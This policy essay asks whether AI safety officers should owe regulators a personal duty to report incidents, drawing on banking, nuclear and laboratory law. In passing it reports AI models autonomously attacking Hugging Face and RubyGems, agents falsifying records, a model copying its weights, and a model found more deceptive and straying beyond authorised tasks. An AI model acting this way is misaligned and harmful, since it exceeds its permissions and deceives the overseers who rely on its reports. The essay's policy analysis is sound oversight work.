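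The European Commission takes a wider view. Its guidelines, like the code, include serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds a court. It is also unclear whether a breach counts when the model is the attacker rather than the target. LawAI thinks it does, partly because the Commission's examples include a model copying out its own weights. Another dispute concerns models not on the European market. OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, came out on 9 July, during the incident.

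OpenAI could therefore have argued that it did not have to report Hugging Face either, but it did. Its reasons for treating RubyGems differently are not public, but LawAI suspects that the uncertain definition was one of them.

Suppose OpenAI's head of safety had owed the AI Office a report on any serious cybersecurity breach. The company's lawyers could still have advised that RubyGems did not count. But the officer would have faced punishment if the lawyers were wrong, and would have lost much less than the company by reporting. That would have given the officer a reason to read an unclear definition broadly, even if the company preferred silence and read it narrowly. However, courts are reluctant to punish people under vague rules, and an officer who knew that might feel safe following the lawyers' advice.

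In California, by contrast, the problem was the definition of a critical safety incident, which legislators had deliberately narrowed. An analysis of SB 53 by the California State Assembly lists amendments that limited certain categories to incidents that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Fixing this problem would require a new definition, because if the state had put the duty on OpenAI's head of safety, that person would have applied the same threshold and could have reached the same answer as the state's own officials.

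A narrow definition also makes it hard for a state that receives no reports to tell whether nothing reportable has happened or companies are ignoring the law. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A signed statement from an officer that there had been no reportable incidents would at least give the state something to check.

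Developers also have discretion long before anything counts as an incident. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which the model sometimes refused dangerous requests. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming the model could do the task but was unwilling to help. This was cautious, but another developer could choose differently and report its model as less capable. California developers can also limit what the state learns, because they send it summaries only of the internal risk assessments they choose to carry out. Safety officers often make or supervise these choices, so a reporting duty on them would leave some of the discretion with the same people.

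### What a company gains from silence

A company concerned only with its legal costs would not have disclosed the Hugging Face breach, as OpenAI did. After the disclosure, California's attorney general announced an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. In November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The maximum fine under SB 53 for failing to report an incident is $1 million. The European Commission could not fine anyone for failing to disclose the RubyGems or Hugging Face incidents when they happened, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August.

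But OpenAI did disclose the breach, and Anthropic published its fourth incident and notified everyone affected. OpenAI may have done so partly because Hugging Face could have discovered and publicised the attack itself, which would have looked much worse for OpenAI. Developers also need customers and governments to trust them. These reasons for candour are weaker when outsiders are unlikely to find out, so companies are probably most tempted to stay silent about purely internal events, where regulators also depend most on insiders.

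Developers sometimes disclose and act on bad news about their own models, even when doing so is expensive. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October release. Saachi Jain, the company's interim head of safety, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. No regulator had ordered the company to hold back the earlier model, and its competitors were releasing theirs at the time.

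OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 is counter-evidence, especially against the claim that only a legal duty can make companies act on safety findings. But OpenAI set the standard that GPT-6.1 failed, and it could set a lower one next time. It had released GPT-6 Astra even though it reported in the model's system card, a published safety report, that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. Withholding a model is also different from telling a regulator what is wrong with it. Under California law, failing an alignment test without hurting anyone is not by itself a critical safety incident. The GPT-6.1 decision therefore weakens the case for a duty to stop releases more than the case for a duty to report.

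### Would a named person decide differently?

No frontier developer has yet had a safety officer who owed a legal duty directly to a regulator, so we can't use the incidents of 2026 to test this premise, but there are some reasons to believe it. The officer would not personally pay for the investigations and lawsuits that might follow a report. A company that wanted to hide an incident would need the officer to risk punishment as well. And an officer who wanted to report could tell the chief executive that the law required it, which would be easier than explaining the decision as a matter of conscience.

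However, many senior employees own shares in their companies, so a damaging report could cost them a lot of money. They also tend to share their colleagues' assumptions about which risks are serious. A personal duty can make someone less willing to hide a risk, but it does much less to help them notice one or recognize that it is important.

Besides RubyGems, the most promising case for a direct duty is the irregular activity OpenAI detected in May. If an officer had known about it and been required to report near misses within a few days, a regulator might have asked questions before the July tests began. But SB 53 does not generally require developers to report near misses, and it is unclear whether the EU's rules cover them. Regulators would have needed a broader definition of a reportable incident and someone willing to apply it.

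### The alternatives

Supporters of a direct duty also have to show that it adds something to the other ways of getting information out of a company.

| Remedy | How the regulator gets inside facts | Who decides what it hears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct duty | The officer must report them | The officer | The officer may not know, or may agree with the company |
| Protected whistleblowing | Any employee may report them | The employee | Everyone may stay silent |
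| Outside auditors | Auditors look for them | The auditor, within the access allowed | Auditors may not know what to ask for |
| Resident government staff | Officials see them on site | The government | Governments have few experts |
| Better definitions | The company must report more of them | The company, with less discretion | The company may not look, or may hide what it finds |

Whistleblower protection only helps if someone decides to speak up. AI employees are willing to criticise their industry. By September, more than 1,000 from leading companies had signed a letter calling for slower development, Mission Local reported. But a regulator cannot learn from a public letter what happened in a particular test. Whistleblowing also tends to work best for serious wrongdoing. An employee is unlikely to risk a career over an odd result that might turn out to be a software fault, even though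 a regulator might want to know about it.

Outside auditors can look for problems without waiting for a whistleblower. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. Developers currently decide how much of this to allow. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have, and said their role would include reporting incidents. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

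METR's account of its work at OpenAI partly supports this criticism. Its investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledged that this worry affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. Auditors with a legal right of access, such as the verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act, would have less reason to worry about this. They would still need to know where to look, and a safety officer with a duty to volunteer information could tell them.

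Hungary has proposed going further, with a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. The idea appeared in an informal discussion paper on AI regulation that its government published in October 2026, and its science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted it in Brussels that December. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reported that the experts could join while a model was still being developed or tested, assess its risks, and slow or stop development if they thought it too dangerous. Tanács argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

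In theory, this addresses the premises better than a direct duty does. The experts would not have to rely on the company's view of what was reportable or judge their own employer, and they could notice things the safety officer had missed. The AI Office can already demand documents and run its own evaluations, and the Commission has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). Staff on site would know much better what to ask for.

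Resident teams of regulators would be hard to staff. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Sending 40 experts to five developers would give each developer eight and leave few people in the unit for other work. Most of the leading developers also do much of their work in the United States, where European officials would probably need consent from the companies or the American government to enter their offices. Giving safety officers a direct duty to the regulator is far cheaper because the company already employs the person who has the information. It could also make a small resident team more effective, since the officer would have to tell the team about problems it hadn't seen.

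Better definitions of reportable incidents would address the Hugging Face breach most directly. LawAI recommends that California require developers to report certain observable events even if no one is harmed, including when a model carries out a cyberattack autonomously, when a model circumvents its developer's controls, and when unreleased weights are removed. It also recommends letting the state add categories without new legislation and compel records and testimony. At present, a report needs only a date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Under the proposed rules, OpenAI would have had to report the breach, and the company and its safety officer would have had little discretion over whether to do so.

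This is a strong argument for changing the definition before changing who has the duty. But no list of events can cover everything, so LawAI would add a catch-all for near misses and other incidents that the developer believes are important for public safety, public health or national security. That would again give the company discretion over what to report. A company's "opinion" is usually whatever its executives and lawyers settle on, and it would be hard to prove that they believed something else. A named officer's opinion is easier to establish from their messages and advice to colleagues. A direct duty would therefore add most in cases that call for judgement.

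In those cases, the threat of punishment is also most likely to make an officer report every weak suspicion. LawAI and GovAI both suggest encouraging candour through safe harbours, which protect people who report an incident from some or all penalties for it. Lawmakers who adopted a direct duty could extend the same protection to the officer, making an early report safer than silence or a long internal debate.

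## What happens when a named employee must report or face punishment?

In some industries, the law already requires individuals to report. In Britain, a bank employee who fails to pass on a suspicion of money laundering can go to prison. Under American nuclear law, a director who knowingly stays silent about a safety defect can be fined. American laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens must name an official whom the government has vetted. British banks now send the authorities hundreds of thousands of reports a year, many of which contain little useful information. In the nuclear and laboratory cases below, organisations instead held back information they should have reported.

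Much of this difference is probably because bank employees report customers, while nuclear executives usually report their own employer, as an AI safety officer would.

### One suspicion at a British bank

Suppose the owner of a small café has paid £9,000 in cash into a bank every week for two months and now wants to send £60,000 abroad. A clerk at the bank suspects that the money comes from crime. Under section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, the clerk commits a crime by not reporting this suspicion to either the bank's nominated officer or the National Crime Agency (NCA) as soon as practicable.

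The nominated officer is the person the bank has chosen to receive these reports. Section 331 of the Act (*Part 7 Money Laundering*) makes it an offence for the officer not to tell the NCA about suspected money laundering as soon as practicable. The duty applies when an internal report like the clerk's gives the officer knowledge or suspicion of laundering, or reasonable grounds for either, and the information identifies the launderer or the money, or is likely to help identify them. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine or both, according to guidance from the Gambling Commission, which regulates casinos and bookmakers.

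Because "reasonable grounds" are enough, an officer who honestly saw nothing wrong can still be guilty. The threshold for suspicion is also low. *Anti-money laundering* (2019), a review by the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, takes the leading test from a Court of Appeal case, *R v Da Silva*. The person must think there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that the facts exist. A vague feeling of unease does not count, but the suspicion need not be firmly grounded. An officer with a reasonable excuse for not reporting has a defence, and the court must consider whether the officer followed guidance that the Treasury had approved.

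Sending the £60,000 while suspecting its origin could be money laundering, so the officer asks the NCA for consent. If the NCA does not refuse within seven working days, the bank may make the payment. If it does refuse, the bank must wait another 31 days, which a judge can extend. The officer can therefore delay a payment on suspicion while the government investigates. A similar rule for AI could delay a model's release for a week after a safety officer reported a concern, without requiring the officer to prove it.

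Section 333A forbids bank staff to tell the café owner about the report or a possible investigation if doing so is likely to prejudice the investigation. This ban on "tipping off" would be hard to copy in AI because a safety officer would often be reporting on colleagues, not an outsider like the café owner, and would need to talk to them to stop the problem.

The officer also discloses a customer's confidential information. Under section 337, a report that meets its conditions does not breach any restriction on disclosure, so the customer cannot successfully sue for breach of confidence. Section 338 gives requests for consent the same protection. An AI safety officer would need an equivalent clause, because the company could otherwise sue under the employment contract or trade secret law.

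Accountancy firms have nominated officers too. ICAEW's *Money Laundering Reporting Officer Guidebook*, from a professional body that supervises many of these firms, says officers should have the authority to report to the NCA "without reference to another person", enough seniority to enforce their decisions, and a procedure for recording why they did or did not pass on each suspicion. The firm must tell its supervisor who the officer is within 14 days of the appointment. HMRC's *Nominated Officer*, guidance for the tax authority's inspectors, tells them to confirm that the officer is senior enough to act "effectively and independently".

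In Britain, section 331 applies only when the officer has received an internal report, so Parliament gave the clerk a personal duty as well. If an AI law bound only the safety officer, an engineer who noticed that model weights had been copied could legally say nothing, and the officer would have nothing to report.

### The case against Thomas Haider

In the United States, the duty to file suspicious activity reports rests on the financial firm, but Thomas Haider's case showed that the government could still pursue the person in charge. Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, which let customers send money through local outlets, some of which were helping fraudsters collect money from their victims.

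In April 2007, MoneyGram's fraud department recommended closing some outlets in Canada. It gave Haider and other managers spreadsheets on 49 of them, which accounted for about 58% of the reported fraud on money sent to Canada over six months. James Ugoh owned or ran four of the outlets, which had drawn 150 fraud complaints and cost customers more than $300,000. Haider had the authority to close outlets, but the sales department objected and he left most of the 49 open. These facts come from Haider's admissions, as set out by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*.

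Haider also organised the compliance programme so that the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally did not see the fraud department's totals for each outlet. MoneyGram filed no reports on many of the worst outlets. This is a serious weakness of any duty that depends on what someone knows, because a manager can keep information from the people who must report it. A frontier developer could do the same by keeping the results of internal monitoring from the staff who prepare incident reports.

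In December 2014, the Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, assessed a $1 million penalty against Haider, MoneyGram's former chief compliance officer, according to Steptoe's *Former MoneyGram CCO Settles with FinCEN and US Attorney's Office*. Haider's lawyers argued that the law did not make individuals responsible for a company's failures. The judge disagreed, citing wording that allowed penalties against individuals such as partners and directors, Thomson Reuters reported. In May 2017, Haider settled for $250,000 and accepted a three-year ban on compliance work at any money transmitter. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017) that the settlement appeared to be FinCEN's largest penalty ever against an individual.

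Compliance officers had reason to find the case alarming, but the facts were extreme. Haider had clear warnings and the power to act on them. A head of safety who could only recommend a halt, as at OpenAI under its 2025 framework, would lack that power. The settlement also came ten years after the spreadsheets, too late to help the customers who lost money in the meantime.

### Nuclear defects

Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 is a closer model for AI because it makes individuals report on their own company to a safety regulator. It covers any "individual director, or responsible officer" of a firm that builds, owns, runs or supplies components for a nuclear facility. Under the U.S. Code's *Compliance with safety regulations* (2022), these people must immediately notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when they obtain "information reasonably indicating" that the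 facility or a component breaks a rule relating to substantial safety hazards or has a defect that could create one.

This trigger differs usefully from Britain's. The information must reasonably indicate a serious problem, so a bare suspicion is not enough, but nobody has to have been hurt. If Congress wrote a similar rule for AI, a safety officer who learned that a model had copied its weights to an outside server would probably have to report it, even though California's law might not require the company to.

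A director or officer need not report if they have "actual knowledge" that the NRC has been adequately informed. This prevents duplicate reports of the same defect. It also gives the officer a reason to check what the company told the regulator. If a similar duty had covered OpenAI's head of safety during the Hugging Face breach, a company report that left out the agents' falsified records might not have been adequate. An officer who knew about the omission would have had to correct it.

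Only someone who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify faces a penalty under this section, and it is civil, with no prison sentence. The amount comes from section 234 of the Atomic Energy Act, which set a ceiling of $100,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. The NRC has since raised the ceiling several times for inflation. The firm must also display the requirements prominently on its premises, so engineers can see that a particular senior person is responsible.

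Punishing executives for knowingly failing to report a problem gives them a reason to avoid learning about it. The NRC's regulations in 10 CFR Part 21, which *§ 21.1 Purpose* describes as the procedures for carrying out section 206, partly address this. A company must evaluate a possible defect within 60 days, or send the NRC an interim report if it needs longer. It must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days of finding a reportable problem. That person then has two days to give the NRC initial notice and 30 days to follow up in writing. MoneyGram's reporting analysts had no similar right to be told what the fraud department had found.

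Sixty days would be much too long for AI, since the main part of the Hugging Face breach lasted less than three weeks. But the basic arrangement would suit a frontier developer well, because the company has to investigate and bring the result to the officer, who cannot then withhold it.

Enforcement has been much weaker than the law's wording suggests. The best-known failure came soon after the law took effect. In February 1978, an engineer at the reactor manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues that plant operators might shut off emergency cooling too early, as operators in Ohio had done the previous year. The company did not pass the warning on to its customers. In March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted. The NRC later proposed a $100,000 fine for the company's handling of safety information but did not single out an individual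 officer for punishment.

In 2011, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general found that the agency had taken no significant enforcement action against plant operators over Part 21 defect reporting for at least eight years, and that operators disagreed about what they had to report. A personal duty that the regulator rarely enforces may still help an officer who wants to report, because the officer can point to the law, but it is unlikely to frighten a reluctant officer into reporting.

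### Responsible Officials at pathogen laboratories

Laboratories in the United States must register with the federal government to hold "select agents", a set of dangerous pathogens and toxins that includes Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Under 42 CFR 73.9, each laboratory must designate a Responsible Official, whom the government approves after a security check. British banking rules also require regulators to approve senior managers, but a Responsible Official has a narrower job.

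The official must have authority to act for the laboratory and must ensure that it follows the rules. They must be physically present at the site, so an executive available only by telephone can't hold the title. They must also arrange yearly inspections and see that staff correct any deficiencies.

Some reporting duties fall on the official by title, such as telling the government when the laboratory identifies a select agent in a diagnostic sample or ends someone's access to the agents. The duty to report a theft, loss or release falls on the registered laboratory, although the official is the obvious person to make the report. The underlying statute allows civil penalties of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation.

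Texas A&M University had a Responsible Official in February 2006, when a researcher there caught brucellosis from one of the listed bacteria. The university reported the infection more than a year later, and only after a watchdog group had requested its records. The government suspended the university's select agent research, and the university settled for $1 million in 2008.

Vetting an official, giving them authority and putting them on site did not guarantee a report. But the government could stop the research, which probably worries a laboratory's management more than a fine on one employee would. A regulator that could suspend a frontier developer's training runs would have the same leverage, no matter who had the duty to report.

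### Why officers report too much

British bankers have a problem with defensive reporting, which means reporting even weak suspicions to avoid punishment. A simple calculation shows why this happens. Suppose a needless report causes the officer 1 unit of trouble, while wrongful silence causes 99. Let *p* be the chance that the matter is real. Reporting then causes 1 × (1 − *p*) units of trouble on average, since the report is needless only if the matter turns out to be nothing. Silence causes 99 × *p*. These are equal when *p* is 1%, so an officer who wants to stay out of trouble reports anything with more than a 1 in 100 chance of being real.

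Defensive reporting can sometimes help the regulator. Suppose there are 1,000 unusual findings, of which 10 each have a 50% chance of being a real problem, 90 have a 5% chance and 900 have a 0.5% chance. On average, 14 are real. A defensive officer who reports anything with at least a 1% chance of being real reports 100 findings and catches an average of 9.5 real problems. An officer with a 10% threshold reports only 10 findings and catches an average of five. The defensive officer catches almost twice as many real problems, but the regulator has ten times as many findings to read. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long the reading takes and how much harm a missed problem would do.

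In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Előd Takáts (2006) showed how the bargain can go wrong. In his model, a bank pays to monitor a transaction and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The bank then decides whether to pay the smaller cost of filing a report. The government sees whether the bank reported, but not how strong the signal was, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it later proves laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

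With a very low fine, the bank does not monitor. With a moderate fine, it monitors and reports only the suspicious transactions. With a very high fine, it reports everything, so the government learns nothing from receiving a report. The government then catches no more launderers than if the bank had not monitored, and society is worse off because the bank has paid for the monitoring and the paperwork.

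Sometimes no fine will make a bank both monitor transactions and report only the suspicious ones. If monitoring is expensive and reporting costs almost nothing, a fine large enough to make the bank monitor will also make it report transactions regardless of what it finds. Takáts calculates that a suitable fine exists only if monitoring costs at most (1 − *a*)(2*d* − 1)/(1 − *d*) times as much as a report, where *a* is the share of transactions that are laundering and *d* is the accuracy of the bank's signal. If 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time, the limit is about eight times the cost of a report. Takáts therefore suggests charging banks for each report, so that they send only those worth the fee.

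He also concludes that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because a government that fears great harm investigates harder even without a report. A bank that stays silent is then more likely to be caught, so a smaller fine has the same effect on it. Applied to AI, this would count against threatening the longest prison sentences for the most catastrophic risks. But the argument holds only if the government can investigate on its own, and AI regulators depend heavily on insiders.

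### What the British reports contain

The Law Commission attributed defensive reporting partly to personal criminal liability combined with the low threshold of suspicion. It also blamed complicated rules and confusion about what suspicion means. Its evidence on motives came largely from what people in the industry told it, though it checked the quality of real reports too.

In a sample of 536 requests for consent, 15% did not meet even the low threshold for suspicion set in *Da Silva*, and only 53% gave reasonable grounds for the suspicion. Of 100 compulsory reports, 13% did not meet the threshold and only 32% gave reasonable grounds. The sample of compulsory reports was small, and the researchers did not ask the police which reports had been useful.

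These figures suggest that only a minority of reports were defensive in the strict sense that the law did not require them. More than four in five met the legal test. Most of the thin reports were made because Parliament required people to report even weak suspicions. A lower penalty might have discouraged some of the needless reports, but a higher threshold for reporting would probably have prevented more.

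The NCA's financial intelligence unit received 463,938 reports in the year to March 2018. The number had risen to 866,616 in the year to March 2025, according to the NCA's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*, and more than four-fifths of those came from banks and similar institutions. The peak was about 901,000 in 2021–22, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. Requests for consent rose even faster than reports, from about 22,600 to about 57,700. The NCA had already told the Law Commission in 2019 that the growth in requests was "unsustainable".

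The reports have some value. In the year to March 2025, the authorities froze a record £383 million in suspected criminal assets, which The Paypers attributed to requests for consent and stronger enforcement. Two former senior detectives and a criminologist told the Law Commission that the police had achieved excellent results from some reports but had not told the banks. Critics replied that investigators wasted time on low-grade material while bigger criminals escaped, and both accounts could easily be true of a system this large.

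Personal liability does not always lead to large numbers of reports. Estate agents, auction houses and art dealers have nominated officers who face the same possible prison sentence as those at banks. In 2024–25, the National Crime Agency received 890 reports from estate and letting agents, 32 from auction houses and 28 from art market businesses. The threat to the individual officer is only one of several reasons banks file so many reports. Banks also handle far more transactions and use software to search them for anything unusual. Regulators watch banks closely, and the fines can be very large.

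Italian evidence also complicates the theory. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after on-site inspections with banks that had not been inspected. Inspected banks then filed more reports, especially if the inspectors had taken some action, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. An inspector can criticise a bank for careless reports as well as missing ones, while a fine for failing to report only encourages more reporting. This is a reason to pair a duty to report with inspections. The study is weaker evidence of how individual employees act when they fear prison, because it examined inspections of banks.

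### Would a handful of AI developers produce the same flood?

AI safety officers probably wouldn't overwhelm a regulator with reports if each report concerned an incident. If one officer at each of five frontier developers sent a report every working day, the regulator would receive about 1,250 a year, roughly as many as the UK's National Crime Agency receives in half a day.

AI reports could take much longer to investigate, though. If each of the 1,250 reports needed as much work as METR's visit to OpenAI, which took three people six days, the regulator would need about 100 full-time investigators, more than twice the staff of the European AI Office's safety unit. Most reports would need only a short look, but even a small number of weak ones could take up the time of the few people able to assess the strong ones.

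A badly chosen trigger could also lead a single company to file a huge number of reports. If a law treated each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic selected for review as a suspicion under the British test, that one search could generate ten times as many reports as Britain's financial system does in a year. The nuclear approach avoids this by letting the company evaluate a possible defect before the officer's deadline starts. An AI law could do the same, but limit the evaluation to days rather than two months.

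In Takáts's model, the government sees only whether a report has arrived. The regulator would have an advantage because, with five officers to deal with, it could also ask each one how likely the problem was to be real and compare the answers with what happened later. If an officer wrote "probably a software fault, but we cannot yet rule out deliberate evasion", the report would be quick to read and hard to mistake for an emergency.

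For AI safety officers, silence seems a greater danger than needless reporting. When a nominated officer reports the café owner needlessly, the café owner suffers most of the harm and may never learn why the payment was late. When an AI safety officer reports needlessly, the officer's own company may face an investigation, a delayed release or a fall in its share price, and colleagues will probably know who was responsible. The harm to the officer from a needless report could be 50 rather than 1, and the regulator might discover only one in ten wrongful silences. The threshold for reporting would then be much higher.

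| Cost of a needless report | Cost of wrongful silence, if discovered | Chance of discovery | The officer reports if the chance of a real problem is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | Certain | 1% |
| 1 | 99 | 1 in 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 99 | Certain | 34% |
| 50 | 99 | 1 in 10 | 83% |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out conscience, which matters to many people who choose to work on AI safety. It also assumes that a justified report does the officer no harm, which is too optimistic when the report may damage their employer or incriminate the officer. Even so, the last row looks more like an AI safety officer's position than the first, and it fits what happened at Babcock & Wilcox and Texas A&M better than it fits British banking.

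Heavier punishment is a fairly weak remedy in this position. Making the penalty for silence ten times larger would lower the threshold in the last row from 83% to 34%. Reducing the harm a needless report does to the officer from 50 to 1 would lower the threshold to 9% with the same penalty. No law could protect an officer that completely, since it cannot stop colleagues from resenting a report or shares from falling. But protection from dismissal and lawsuits could remove a good part of that harm without threatening anyone with prison.

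The regulator could also make unreported concerns easier to discover. It could require safety officers to keep the kind of record that ICAEW recommends, with a short note of each serious concern they received but did not report, and why. Inspectors could then read a sample of these notes. An officer who had made a reasonable judgement would have evidence of it, and would have less need to protect themselves by sending the regulator every odd test result.

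## What happens when the regulator approves and can punish individual managers?

Since 2016, senior managers at British banks have needed a regulator's approval to take up their jobs. The regulator can fine or ban them if they run their part of the bank carelessly, and they must volunteer any information the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. This system, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, is an obvious model for a law on AI safety officers. The regime makes it much easier to tell who is responsible for what. But regulators have fined few senior managers, and most of the evidence that the regime improves behaviour comes from the opinions of the firms it covers.

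### Why Britain made responsibility personal

British taxpayers rescued several large banks in the 2008 financial crisis, but regulators struggled to punish the people who had run them. The best-known exception was Peter Cummings, head of corporate lending at HBOS, whom the regulator fined £500,000 and banned in 2012. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. If a whole committee had approved a disastrous loan, it was hard to show that any one member had broken a rule.

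Parliament's original law would have presumed a senior manager guilty of misconduct if the bank broke a rule in the manager's area, unless the manager could show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The government dropped this presumption before the regime began, so the regulator has to prove that the manager failed to take those steps. Parliament also created a crime, with a sentence of up to seven years, for senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail. Prosecutors do not appear to have used it.

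Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

### How the regime works

A bank that wants to appoint a chief risk officer, for example, must first check that the candidate is "fit and proper", which covers honesty, competence and financial soundness. It gets references and a criminal records check, then applies to the regulators, who can refuse. They have three months to decide, which the government plans to cut to two. The FCA already decides 94.7% of applications within two months, according to its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026). If a bank needs a stand-in at short notice, it has 12 weeks to apply, and the stand-in can keep working until the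 regulators decide.

Frontier developers would need a similar allowance, because their safety leaders can change suddenly. When Saachi Jain became OpenAI's interim head of safety in July 2026, a rule like this would have let her start at once and given the company until about October to seek approval for her or someone else.

Each senior manager also has a statement of responsibilities, which is given to the regulators and lists the parts of the business the manager answers for. Banks must keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so that gaps are easier to spot. Under similar rules, OpenAI would have to write down who answers for each part of the safety officer's job, which is split between the head of safety, the head of preparedness and the vice president of research and safety. Since April 2026, British firms have had up to six months to report changes to these documents.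 That would be too slow for AI companies, which can reorganise their safety teams and release several models in that time.

Once in the job, the manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules. To show a breach of this "duty of responsibility", the regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and the manager failed to do what someone in their position could reasonably have done. White & Case's *FCA extends non-financial misconduct rules* (2026) explains that, for misconduct such as bullying, the FCA would not hold a manager in breach if they could not reasonably have known about it or lacked authority to deal with it. The same limit would protect an AI safety officer who could only recommend a halt, and the regulator would look instead at whoever had rejected the recommendation.

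### A standing duty of openness

Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 is the part of the regime most relevant to a duty to report. It requires senior managers to disclose any information the regulators would reasonably expect to be told, even if the regulators have not asked for it. The rule does not list reportable incidents or set a minimum level of harm, and it applies for as long as the manager holds the job. Simmons & Simmons' *Flash SMCR+ View* explains that managers must also disclose personal matters that would be material to their fitness for the role.

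A rule like this would have covered several events in 2026 that may not have met the legal definitions of an incident. If OpenAI's head of safety knew in May that the company had detected irregular activity, they could hardly have claimed that a regulator would not want to hear about it. The rule would also help when an officer sincerely believes there is no danger. For example, Anthropic's officer would probably have had to tell the regulator that METR disagreed with the company about whether its models had crossed a warning threshold.

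The disadvantage is that the officer has to guess what the regulator expects. Bank managers can learn this from years of guidance, published cases and meetings with supervisors. The FCA is still adding to its guidance, and a further part on Conduct Rule 4 took effect on 1 September 2026, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). A new AI regulator would have no such history, so it would need to publish examples early and answer officers who asked whether to report something.

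British regulators do punish managers who mislead them. In 2023, the FCA decided to ban and fine Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, for approving a letter to the FCA that misdescribed his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 and set the fine at about £1.1 million. But the FCA had the letter as evidence, and it is much harder to prove that a manager knew something important and kept quiet.

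### TSB's computer failure

In April 2018, TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its accounts to a new computer platform. The data transferred successfully, but online banking, mobile banking and branch systems failed. The failures disrupted all 550 branches and affected 1.9 million customers. TSB took about eight months to resolve them fully.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) sets out what Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had done wrong. His statement of responsibilities covered designing and managing the move. He was also responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, its Spanish parent company's technology arm, which was building the platform. Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish business before joining TSB.

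The project was already late, and Abarca had played a key part in postponing it from November 2017. Some services that went live early had run into problems, but he did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could cope. Seventeen days before the move, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and SABIS was relying partly on its own suppliers' assurances, which contained caveats. The PRA described some of these assurances as "statements of good intention or expectation rather than statements of fact".

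Abarca then signed a statement supporting the move. In a single paragraph, it said that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its letter. He did not attach the letter, and the board's papers did not include it. He also had not checked whether SABIS had critically examined its suppliers' assurances.

The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps, but did not find him dishonest or reckless. It set his fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, or £116,600, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. It had already fined TSB £18.9 million after a similar discount.

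An AI safety officer could easily be in Abarca's position. Before a release, the officer might read only summaries from several internal teams and an outside contractor, then assure the chief executive that they had found the model safe. By the standard the PRA applied to Abarca, the officer should find out which tests were unfinished, ask whether "safe" described a result or an expectation, and pass on the caveats. This is demanding but seems fair, because it concerns how carefully the officer worked, which a regulator can judge without deciding whether the model was safe.

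The PRA's decision came five years after the failure. That would be very slow for AI, since ChatGPT was only four years old in November 2026.

### Has it worked?

The regulators have opened many investigations but issued few fines. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports that on 27 April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other people under the regime. The law firm expected more fines over the following two years, but the published total still appears to be small. Besides the cases above, the fines include £642,430 for Staley in 2018, after he tried to identify a whistleblower while running Barclays, and about £119,000 for a former chief executive of Wyelands Bank in 2024.

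The small number of fines is hard to interpret. Managers may be more careful because they fear punishment, or the regulators may have found that cases against individuals are slow and difficult to prove.

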